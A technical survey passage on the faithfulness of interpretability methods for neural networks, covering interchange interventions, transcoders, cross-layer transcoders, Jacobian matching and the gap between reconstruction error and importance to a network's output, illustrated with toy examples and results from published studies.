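Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v. On ordinary inputs, u tracks the feature but has no effect on the output, and v could affect the output but is always 0. The base input gives (0, 0) and the source input gives (2, 0). Copying u alone from source to base gives (2, 0), which doesn't change the output, and copying v alone leaves (0, 0). But patching only along the diagonal between the u and v axes gives (1, 1), which changes the output because v is now 1. A search for the direction with the largest effect would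 choose this diagonal, although neither u nor v normally carries the feature to the output.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of DAS, objects that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the cases seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, the reply also argues that explanations found with DAS remain useful for prediction and control. That defence satisfies the output standard but does not address the complaint that the model normally works in another way.

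By 2025, researchers were asking this question about interventions in general, not just one method. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that copying individual activations from one input to another will almost always produce unnatural combinations if you try enough pairs of inputs. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. In experiments, DAS, sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between two groups of activations all moved activations away from their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues also note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much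 as 15.

Such states are often harmless, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part. To show when they are harmful, Grant and colleagues built a small network that answers "class A" if the sum of three units is above zero. They then added the average difference between the classes to activations from class B.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
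| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second example, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The answer changes to class A in both cases. In the first, only unit 3 produces this answer, and unit 3 is never active on natural examples. Moving the altered activations in this case to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations removes unit 3's effect, and the answer goes back to class B. In the second, unit 1 produces the answer, as it does for a real member of class A.

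The change is good evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer "class A", but not that the network normally recognises class A this way. It can also have hidden side effects. Grant and colleagues extended the example so that the same change produced class A in one context and, in another, a third class that the unaltered network would not have chosen there.

As a partial remedy, they penalised DAS for producing activations far from natural ones that have the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the altered activations more natural without reducing IIA. But the penalty does not distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

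*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect the harmful ones. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt but could become active after an intervention. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions depended on them.

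DAS often found the planted pathways. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about someone, such as a king, with "he" or "she". When the pathways involved units outside their normal range, 81–100% of successful DAS interventions worked mainly through these pathways. In a task on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the share was at most about 7% for GPT-2 but 47–76% for Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen conclude that if a hidden pathway is easier to use than the model's own mechanism, a high IIA is no evidence about that mechanism.

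Measuring how far interventions push activations from natural ones did not screen out the misleading interventions. On the pronoun task, the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones by two common measures of distance.

A better test, by Liu and Chen, forced each unit later in the network back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This identified most of the misleading successes when individual units had left their normal range, but was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

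In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions showed signs of relying on units outside their normal range. The one exception came when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, and about 30% of its successes on the verb task showed such signs. These figures are only partly reassuring about standard interventions, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of unit values was unusual.

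The best available check on a swap is therefore to look at activations after the intervention as well as at the output. These activations can also be used to improve swaps. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on GPT-2 with a penalty for unusual later activations, the share of successes in the pronoun task that relied on visible planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

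### The same function with different activations

All these problems concern rival accounts of one network. Two networks can also compute the same function with different activations, as the add-first and double-first networks do. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out for networks that multiply an input x by one matrix of weights, W₁, and then by another, W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

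$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

so the outputs stay the same while the hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x. With one neuron per layer, a network with weights 1 and 1 returns its input, and so does one with weights 10 and 0.1. Given 3, the first has a hidden activation of 3 and the second has one of 30.

Networks can produce the same outputs with very different internal activations. Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing any output. They also altered a non-linear network that classifies handwritten digits so that its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still gave every image in its training set the same label as before.

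Networks can also have the same hidden activations but compute different functions, because they may differ only in later weights. This affects a standard method in neuroscience, which compares two systems by how well a linear formula predicts one system's activity from the other's. In simulations, these scores depended mainly on which kind of solution the networks had, and much less on whether they computed the same function. A high neural predictivity score is therefore weak evidence that two systems compute the same function.

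Braun and colleagues also asked what would make activations reflect the task. Robustness to noise in the weights requires it, at least in these linear networks, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. For suitably scaled weight noise, the expected error is smallest when the hidden activations and the second layer's weights are small overall, and this determines how similar the activations for any two inputs are.

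The one-neuron network with weights 1 and 1 and the one with weights 10 and 0.1 both return 1 on an input of 1. If we add 0.1 to the second weight of each, the first network returns 1.1 but the other returns 2.

On the output standard, the two networks can count as running the same algorithm, because an alignment that allows any invertible linear map can undo Q. The activation standard distinguishes them, because an account that predicts a hidden value of 3 is right about one network and wrong about the other. This difference doesn't affect outputs while the weights stay fixed, but it may matter to someone who plans to retrain or compress the network.

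### Two ways of multiplying

In 2026, researchers argued in an online post that cross-layer transcoders, the kind Ameisen and colleagues used, can leave out steps that a model takes. One commenter replied that they cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions about the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers disagreed, giving the example of two models that multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every new input, but their internal steps would differ.

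The example is more of a problem for the commenter than for the output standard, because that standard also allows internal interventions. To multiply 12 by 13, the school method adds 12×3 = 36 to 12×10 = 120. Repeated addition also reaches 36 after three steps. Suppose we replace the 36 in each method with the value at the same point in a run on 12×14. The school method has 48 there, so its answer changes from 156 to 168. Repeated addition still has 36 there, so its answer stays at 156.

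If the commenter is right, researchers can use any account that keeps predicting correctly, and the thousands of explanations of the XOR network are harmless as long as they predict the same outputs. The best way to choose between accounts is then to look for inputs on which their predictions differ. If the author is right, comparing predictions is not enough for anyone who wants to know what steps a model takes, such as whether it works out an answer or recalls it.

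In many practical cases the two positions lead to the same research, because an account that gets the mechanism wrong often mispredicts the output on some new input. The choice between them matters most when nobody can find that input, or when testing the model on it would be too dangerous.

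## Can a wrong mechanism reproduce the activations?

Checking activations as well as outputs rules out many wrong accounts, but not all. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains why such checks help and gives a small example in which they fail. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, presents the August 2025 note as preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

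Olah is concerned that a transcoder, which models the computation as well as the activations, can produce the right output by a different mechanism than the model uses. A sparse autoencoder models only the activations. If its features are understandable and add up to the right activations, they are a valid description of what the activations contain, even if they are awkward for working out what the model does next. Olah admits underestimating how much changed when researchers adopted transcoders in 2024.

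### Why matching every step helps

Many sorting algorithms turn the same list into the same sorted list. Olah suggests that if two of them also had the same memory contents after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm.

Bubble sort swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while selection sort swaps the smallest remaining number into the first unsorted position. On the list 3, 2, 1, bubble sort passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3, whereas selection sort gets to 1, 2, 3 in one swap. But on 3, 1, 2, both pass through 1, 3, 2 and then reach 1, 2, 3. Comparing intermediate states distinguishes the two algorithms only on lists where those states differ.

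Transcoders are similarly constrained. Each one must predict the network's real values using a single non-linear step, so it has little room to compute them differently from the network, although Olah's example shows that it still can.

### Memorising a repeated input

The original network in the example has one layer, which returns the absolute value of each number in its input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

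ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one neuron handles positive numbers and another handles negative ones. Most of the inputs are random, with each number either zero or between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns the original neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

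$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here the numbers λ and b set how closely an input must resemble p to activate the feature. When the feature is active, it outputs p. The original network processes p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something the network did not.

This happens because the transcoder is trained to be sparse. The original network needs three active neurons to handle p, but the transcoder can do it with one feature. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether such features appeared. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also stopped responding to p.

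A simplified version with three non-negative numbers shows the effect. Suppose λ is 1, b is 2, and the ordinary feature for each number now subtracts the other two, so the feature for x₁ computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

| Input | Original output | Active neurons | Transcoder output | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
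| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 2 | (0.2, 0, 0) | 1 |

The transcoder gives the correct output for the repeated input and for inputs with only one non-zero number. Its output is wrong when two of the three numbers are positive, but these inputs add little to the average error if they are rare in the training data.

### Matching local rates of change

The mistake is easier to find if we make small changes to the input. If we raise the first number of (1, 1, 1) to 1.1, the original network returns (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) because its memorising feature raises all three numbers together.

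A layer's Jacobian is the table of these local rates of change, with an entry for the effect of each input number on each output number. At (1, 1, 1), the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposed penalising the transcoder during training for the squared differences between the entries:

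$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

In the simplified example this is 6, because six entries differ by 1, although the reconstruction error at the same point is zero. Computing every entry would be very expensive for a large layer, so Olah estimates the penalty by multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v and comparing the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\,v\rVert^2$$

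The constant K depends on how one draws v. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, K is 1. In the example, two of the eight possible vectors then give 12 and the other six give 4, so the average is 6, as it should be.

With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared from Olah's toy model, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah does not claim that the method is ideal, since a transcoder might improve its Jacobian match by learning features with large weights that are barely active, which would add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real networks, which often spread one feature over several neurons that also serve other features. If a feature uses ten neurons, the Jacobian may contain one large effect that belongs to the feature and nine small ones that are side effects of sharing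 neurons.

Some evidence suggests that real transcoders have this problem. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original layers in the 18-layer model from Anthropic's circuit tracing work. The match appeared to get worse as the transcoders got larger. Ameisen and colleagues had found that reconstruction error on the same model fell with transcoder size, so the usual score improved while this measure of the mechanism got worse.

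One reason is that a transcoder with few active features can respond to small changes in only a few independent ways. The memorising feature, for instance, can only move all three outputs together. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried replacing each feature with a small linear transformation, which can respond in many ways while it is active. These replacements matched the original Jacobians substantially better at the same sparsity, though the work is preliminary.

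### Skipping a step

A cross-layer transcoder can be wrong in a different way, because its features contribute to the outputs of later layers as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), the work behind the online exchange about multiplication, demonstrates this on a hand-built network.

The network takes four inputs, each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). It does this in two steps. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

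$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

One neuron in the second layer then checks whether both pairs differ:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the two values in each pair differ. Here e is 1+1−1 = 1 and h is 1+1−1 = 1, while f and g are zero, so i is 1+1−1 = 1. On (1, −1, 1, 1), only the values in the first pair differ. e is still 1, but h is ReLU(1−1−1) = 0, so i is 1−1 = 0.

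| Input (a, b, c, d) | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1, 1), true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1), false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer, reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly but never used a feature in the second layer. It used only eight features in the first layer, which acted as a lookup table. Four corresponded to the inputs for which the answer is true, and set the values of both layers directly. The other four detected pairs that did not differ and cancelled the corresponding values.

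For example, a feature in a single layer can compute ReLU(a−b−c+d−3), which is 1 on (1, −1, −1, 1) and 0 on the other 15 inputs. When it is active, it can add 1 to e and h in the first layer and 1 to i in the second. All five neurons then have the right values, with one active feature in place of three active neurons. Eleven more features of this kind would complete the table, one for each remaining input that activates any neuron. The trained transcoder needed only eight features because they overlapped.

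In the transcoder's account, the inputs determine i directly, but in the network i depends on e, f, g and h. We can test the account by setting h to 0 after the first layer has run on (1, −1, −1, 1). The network's i drops to ReLU(1+0−1) = 0. The lookup feature still predicts 1 because it depends only on the original inputs.

Cutting the connection between the layers shows that the second layer depends on what the first computes. Removing neuron i also breaks the network, but this shows only that something in the second layer produces the answer.

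Comparing activations on new inputs can also expose the mistake. On (0.9, −0.9, −0.9, 0.9), the network's e and h are both 0.8, and its i is 0.6. The single lookup feature gives 0.6 for all three. It gets the output right but the intermediate values wrong, so here a test on activations finds an error that a test on outputs misses.

Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, also reconstructed this network perfectly, but they recovered the second step. Although both approximations scored perfectly, only the ordinary transcoders captured the network's mechanism correctly.

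### Why training favours the shortcut

The way training measures sparsity favours this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues penalise a feature according to its activation multiplied by the combined length of all the vectors it writes to different layers. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The combined length is √(1+1+1+1) = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 4. If training instead fixes the number of active features, a feature that is already active in an early layer can replace later ones without any added penalty.

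The researchers suggest adding up the lengths separately for each layer, so that writing to four layers would incur a penalty of 4. They have not tested this, but someone who tried it on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how features were distributed across layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, so that it could still skip steps, but only a few at a time.

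The same property can also make the diagram much easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

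However, the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer version showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the simpler diagram leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

### Evidence from real language models

If cross-layer transcoders skip steps in real models, they should use early features more than per-layer transcoders do. The paper with the XOR example reports this pattern in GPT-2 Small. Its cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while comparably trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

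They then traced which features contributed to the most likely next token in Gemma 2 2B, using a few dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily from layer to layer, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of them came from the first two layers.

They also studied one prompt closely. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The two methods gave different explanations:

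- **Per-layer transcoders** suggested that general knowledge of language plays a part. One group of features promoted words related to selling, and another promoted present-tense verbs.
- **The cross-layer transcoder** suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. Its important features connected mostly to the first two layers, and it had no counterpart to the present-tense features.

The present-tense features were not specific to the licence. They became active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

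This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true steps in either model. If a model merely carries a feature forward, a cross-layer transcoder is supposed to represent it once, in an early layer, so a correct account would also show some concentration in early layers. In the licence example, steering shows that the present-tense features *can* affect the verb, but the model may still rely mainly on memory. The Gemma transcoders also came from different projects, so differences in training could explain some of the disagreement.

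A later result supports only part of the argument. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token, which it could distribute freely over 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 on average, more than expected given how easy early layers are to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to how easily features can write to later layers. But the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, near the middle, where reconstruction was hardest, so the transcoder had not moved most of its active features to the early layers.

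Another approach studies a task whose mechanism researchers already know fairly well. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a cross-layer transcoder produced features broadly similar to these neurons, but some were much narrower. One contributed only when the starting year was 11, and Goodfire compares such features to lookups for special cases. Goodfire used only this prompt to choose which features to examine, which may have favoured ones specialised for 11.

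### Perturbing the replacement and the original

Ameisen and colleagues recognised that a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different mechanism from the original model's. They hoped to reduce this risk by training on varied text and requiring a match at every layer. They also tested the result by applying the same perturbations to the replacement model and the original.

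They used the version of the replacement model that exactly matches the original on one prompt, and held attention patterns fixed in both models. They then changed the activations at one token by adding a random vector, adding the vector to which a particular feature responds, or altering a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last change the most natural.

One layer later, the normalised squared error was about 0.4, which fits the cosine similarity of about 0.8 already mentioned. When two equally large changes have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared difference between them is 0.4 times the squared size of either one. So the replacement model was roughly right about the immediate effect of a change, but clearly not exact.

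The direction of the effects became gradually less accurate over later layers, while their size could become completely wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, even though they reconstructed activations better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the replacement model holds fixed a rescaling step that the original model recomputes after each change. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction, so the problem is not specific to the cross-layer design.

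Ameisen and colleagues got a better result from a narrower test. They removed one feature at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in their diagrams. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the diagrams put the effects in the right order of size. They ignored whether each effect was positive or negative, so the result shows the diagrams are fairly good at identifying which features matter to which others, but not that they get the sign right.

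This helps explain how swapping Texas for California could work even though the replacement model was so inaccurate many layers later. In such experiments, the researchers usually changed several features together, chose the layer where the change had the greatest effect, and checked only whether the results went in the expected direction. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the original model produced the answer "Sacramento", so the experiment did not depend entirely on the replacement model being accurate. But an account can pass such a test and still be wrong about many of the finer steps.

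Small errors in activations can also have large effects later in the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) left out a part of the training objective that helps the approximated layers work with the rest of the model. The error in the activations was still very low, but the output probabilities moved further from the original model's, especially when transcoders replaced the final layers.

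### Recovering known neurons

Predicting activations may still be informative despite these failures. To find out how much it reveals, researchers need a network whose parts they already know, but toy models usually have very simple tasks. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model built for this purpose and trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones can contribute at each token. The neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model. For example, one responds to loud noises, and another to the lesson at the end of a story.

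Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one of these MLPs, without using their knowledge of its neurons. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, enough to represent the real neurons exactly. The sparse autoencoder reconstructed the MLP's output from the output itself, while the transcoder predicted it from the input.

Each real neuron adds a fixed vector to the output when it is active, scaled by its activation. To measure recovery, the researchers found the most similar vector among the learned features and averaged the similarities:

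$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\, \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

Here uᵢ is the vector of a real neuron, rⱼ is the vector of a learned feature, and N is the number of neurons. A perfect recovery would score 1.

| | Reconstruction error | Similarity to real neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the sparse autoencoder's, and its features were much closer to the real neurons. This is surprising because the sparse autoencoder has the easier task, since it is given the output it must reproduce. Korznikov and colleagues think this is its weakness, because it can learn any features convenient for rebuilding the output, while a transcoder must also learn which inputs produce which outputs.

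The transcoder's design closely resembles the MLP's, which might have given it an unfair advantage. But it still won when the researchers allowed four or 16 active features instead of eight, and when they enforced sparsity in two other ways. These versions could not copy the MLP's rule for choosing active neurons.

The extra tests also suggest that lower error does not fully explain the result. A transcoder with four active features had almost the same error (0.024) as a sparse autoencoder with 16, but its similarity to the real neurons was 0.66, against 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. What an approximation has to predict, and from what input, can matter as much as its accuracy.

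The transcoder, the better method, missed only 1% of the variation in the MLP's output, but its similarity score of 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45° between a real neuron's vector and its closest match. One possible reason for the gap is that the similarity score counts every neuron equally, while rarely active neurons contribute little to reconstruction error. The experiment covered a single layer of a small model designed to be sparse, so it does not show whether a cross-layer transcoder would recover the connections between layers.

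### Which tests exclude which errors

The two toy examples make it possible to compare tests directly. The table uses the simplified versions of both transcoders.

| Test | Memorised input | Skipped step |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction on training inputs | Shows only on rare inputs | No error at all |
| Reconstruction on new inputs | Detects it on (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Detects it on (0.9, −0.9, −0.9, 0.9) |
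| Comparing each layer's Jacobian | Detects it at (1, 1, 1) | Detects that i does not respond to h |
| Changing a value between layers | Does not apply to a single layer | Detects it when h is set to 0 |

Testing reconstruction on new inputs is a good way to detect memorisation, but some wrong accounts, such as the one with the 2(b−a) term, reproduce the activations on every possible input and fail only after an intervention.

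Comparing Jacobians is equivalent to making very small interventions, if one measures each layer's response to its own input. Measuring only from the start of the network to the end can miss a skipped step. For instance, the network's i and the lookup feature respond identically to small changes in a, b, c and d at (1, −1, −1, 1). Larger changes need a direct test because they may activate a neuron that was inactive.

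Low reconstruction error on ordinary text is therefore the weakest of these tests, though researchers report it most often. To judge whether an account follows the network's own steps, they should also test whether it predicts later activations after an earlier one has changed. On that test, the best-studied replacement model was roughly right for one layer and much less reliable after several.

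## How much of a model's activity does its output depend on?

An account that doesn't explain some of a network's activations may still capture everything that affects the network's output. Reconstruction error can't show whether it does, because it weights all variation in the activations equally, including variation that doesn't affect later layers.

### Variance and importance

Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v. On the test inputs, u is either 10 or −10 and v is either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The network returns v, so u has no effect on the output. But the variance of u is 100 and the variance of v is 1, so u accounts for about 99% of the layer's total variance.

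| Approximation | Reconstruction error | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces u, always guesses 0 for v | 1/101, about 1% | Always 0, so always wrong |
| Reproduces v, always guesses 0 for u | 100/101, about 99% | Always right |

More generally, suppose the output is s₁u + s₂v, and the approximation makes unrelated errors e₁ and e₂ that average zero. The average squared error in the output is then

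$$s_1^2\,\mathbb{E}[e_1^2] + s_2^2\,\mathbb{E}[e_2^2]$$

Reconstruction error leaves out s₁ and s₂, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. In the example, s₁ is 0 and s₂ is 1.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, similarly defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. Salfati kept only the eight highest-variance directions out of 768 in the middle layers of GPT-2. These held about 95% of the variance, but perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens the model is choosing between) rose from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, with 99.9% of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145.

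Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70–99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is a few extremely large activations, which make later tokens attend to particular positions. A sparse autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, the usual score, but missed 33% of the variance outside this direction. Removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the harm that the sparse autoencoders did to the models' predictions by up to 44%, so the usual score had missed errors that affected the output.

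How much variance a property takes up can also depend on how easily a network learns it. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy and one hard. In the layer before the output, the easy property took up over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network used both in the same way.

### Training on outputs directly

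If minimising reconstruction error makes a sparse autoencoder learn the wrong things, it can be trained on the model's outputs instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They put a sparse autoencoder into a model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the autoencoder to keep the output probabilities the same. Their method still penalises active features, but it doesn't require the autoencoder to reproduce the activations it replaces.

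The drawback is that the altered activations may reach the right output by a different route. Suppose a later layer adds two activations, which are 3 and 0 in the original network. An end-to-end autoencoder could produce 0 and 3 instead, and the sum would be the same. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version with an added penalty for errors in later layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \varphi\,\lVert z\rVert_1 + \beta\sum_{k}\lVert \hat h_k - h_k\rVert^2$$

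The first term is the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the autoencoder, and the second penalises the feature values z. The sum covers the layers after the autoencoder, and φ and β are weights. The table compares three autoencoders at one layer of GPT-2 Small that increase the model's average prediction loss by similar amounts.

| What the training rewards | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in loss |
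|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The autoencoder trained on reconstruction needed about twice as many active features as the others, which suggests that many of its features have little effect on the output. But the one trained only on outputs reproduced later activations much less accurately, and retraining it from a different random start produced quite different features. The added penalty largely fixed both problems.

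Braun and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2 Small that resembles u in the example. It had the most variance of any direction at its layer, which is later than the one in the table. When they replaced its value at every token after the first with one from another text, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01. Doing the same to any of the next 29 directions by variance changed the output more. The autoencoder trained on reconstruction still reproduced this direction accurately. The one trained on outputs and later activations reproduced it almost perfectly at the first token but mostly left it out after that, so the same direction may matter in one position and not in another.

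Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced the compute needed for end-to-end training by training on reconstruction for most of the run and adding the output objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training. Small linear corrections achieved much of the same improvement, but combining them with the short final stage added little. Karvonen infers that autoencoders trained on reconstruction share an error that is easy to correct. On other tests of the features, some results improved and others got worse.

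The risk that replacement layers reach the same output by a different route grows with the number of layers replaced. With a transcoder at each of ten layers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to mix original and replaced layers, and training on only one mixture may produce transcoders that fail in others. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* therefore also passes activations from each model through the remaining layers of the other, and penalises any change in the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that methods trained end to end were less robust than its own method when the test procedure differed from the training procedure.

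### Keeping only the most active neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski went further by using the network's own neurons instead of learned features. With a linear correction, these beat transcoders on replacement error but not on reconstruction error. Of the 10,240 neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, they typically kept the 32, 64 or 128 most active at each token. The correction applies a learned matrix W and offset b to the output y of the reduced MLP:

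$$\hat y = Wy + b$$

The later additions improved only reconstruction. The first was a second matrix that read the MLP's input directly, and the next was an extra adjustment for each active neuron. The pattern was similar in other models.

The correction has no access to the discarded neurons' activations, so it can't recover what they computed on a particular input, but it can learn what they usually contribute when certain other neurons are active. The result therefore shows that a few neurons are enough to approximate the outputs on ordinary text, but not that the others do nothing.

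Training the correction partly on KL divergence also favoured the neurons, and Karvonen's results suggest that transcoders would benefit from similar training. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) found that further training on KL divergence can improve transcoders when they replace the original MLP. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same correction. This objection weakens the claim that neurons beat transcoders, but it doesn't explain why the additions improved only reconstruction, since they were also trained partly on KL divergence.

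### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. A feature reads from one direction and writes to another, and a strongly active neuron does approximately the same. They call a feature a neuron feature if both of its directions have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. The table gives the share of neuron features in transcoders for four sizes of Gemma 3, measured two-thirds of the way through each model with a threshold of 0.6.

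| Model | Share of all features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations because they are active far more often than other features. They are less common in early layers: under the stricter threshold, they accounted for 22% of active features in the first half of Gemma 3 4B and 53% in the second half.

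The neuron features also account for nearly all of the transcoder's match with the MLP's Jacobian, the quantity Olah proposed to match during training. On Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, whether Shabalin and Piotrowski used all the features or only the neuron features. With only the other features, it was about 0.05. The transcoder that memorised (1, 1, 1) in the simplified version of Olah's example scores 0.58 at that point. A transcoder with few active features could not reach 1, but in late layers an equal number of the MLP's own neurons, without any correction, scored 0.1–0.2 higher.

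This is good evidence that the other features poorly describe the MLP's local computation. It is weaker evidence that they are irrelevant to the model's output, because a Jacobian includes every small effect on the MLP's output, whether or not later layers use it.

Results from retraining are mixed. In one type of transcoder with about 260,000 features, roughly 20,000 reappeared after training from a different random start, and most were neuron features. In another type of the same size, 67,000 reappeared, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the other stable features represent.

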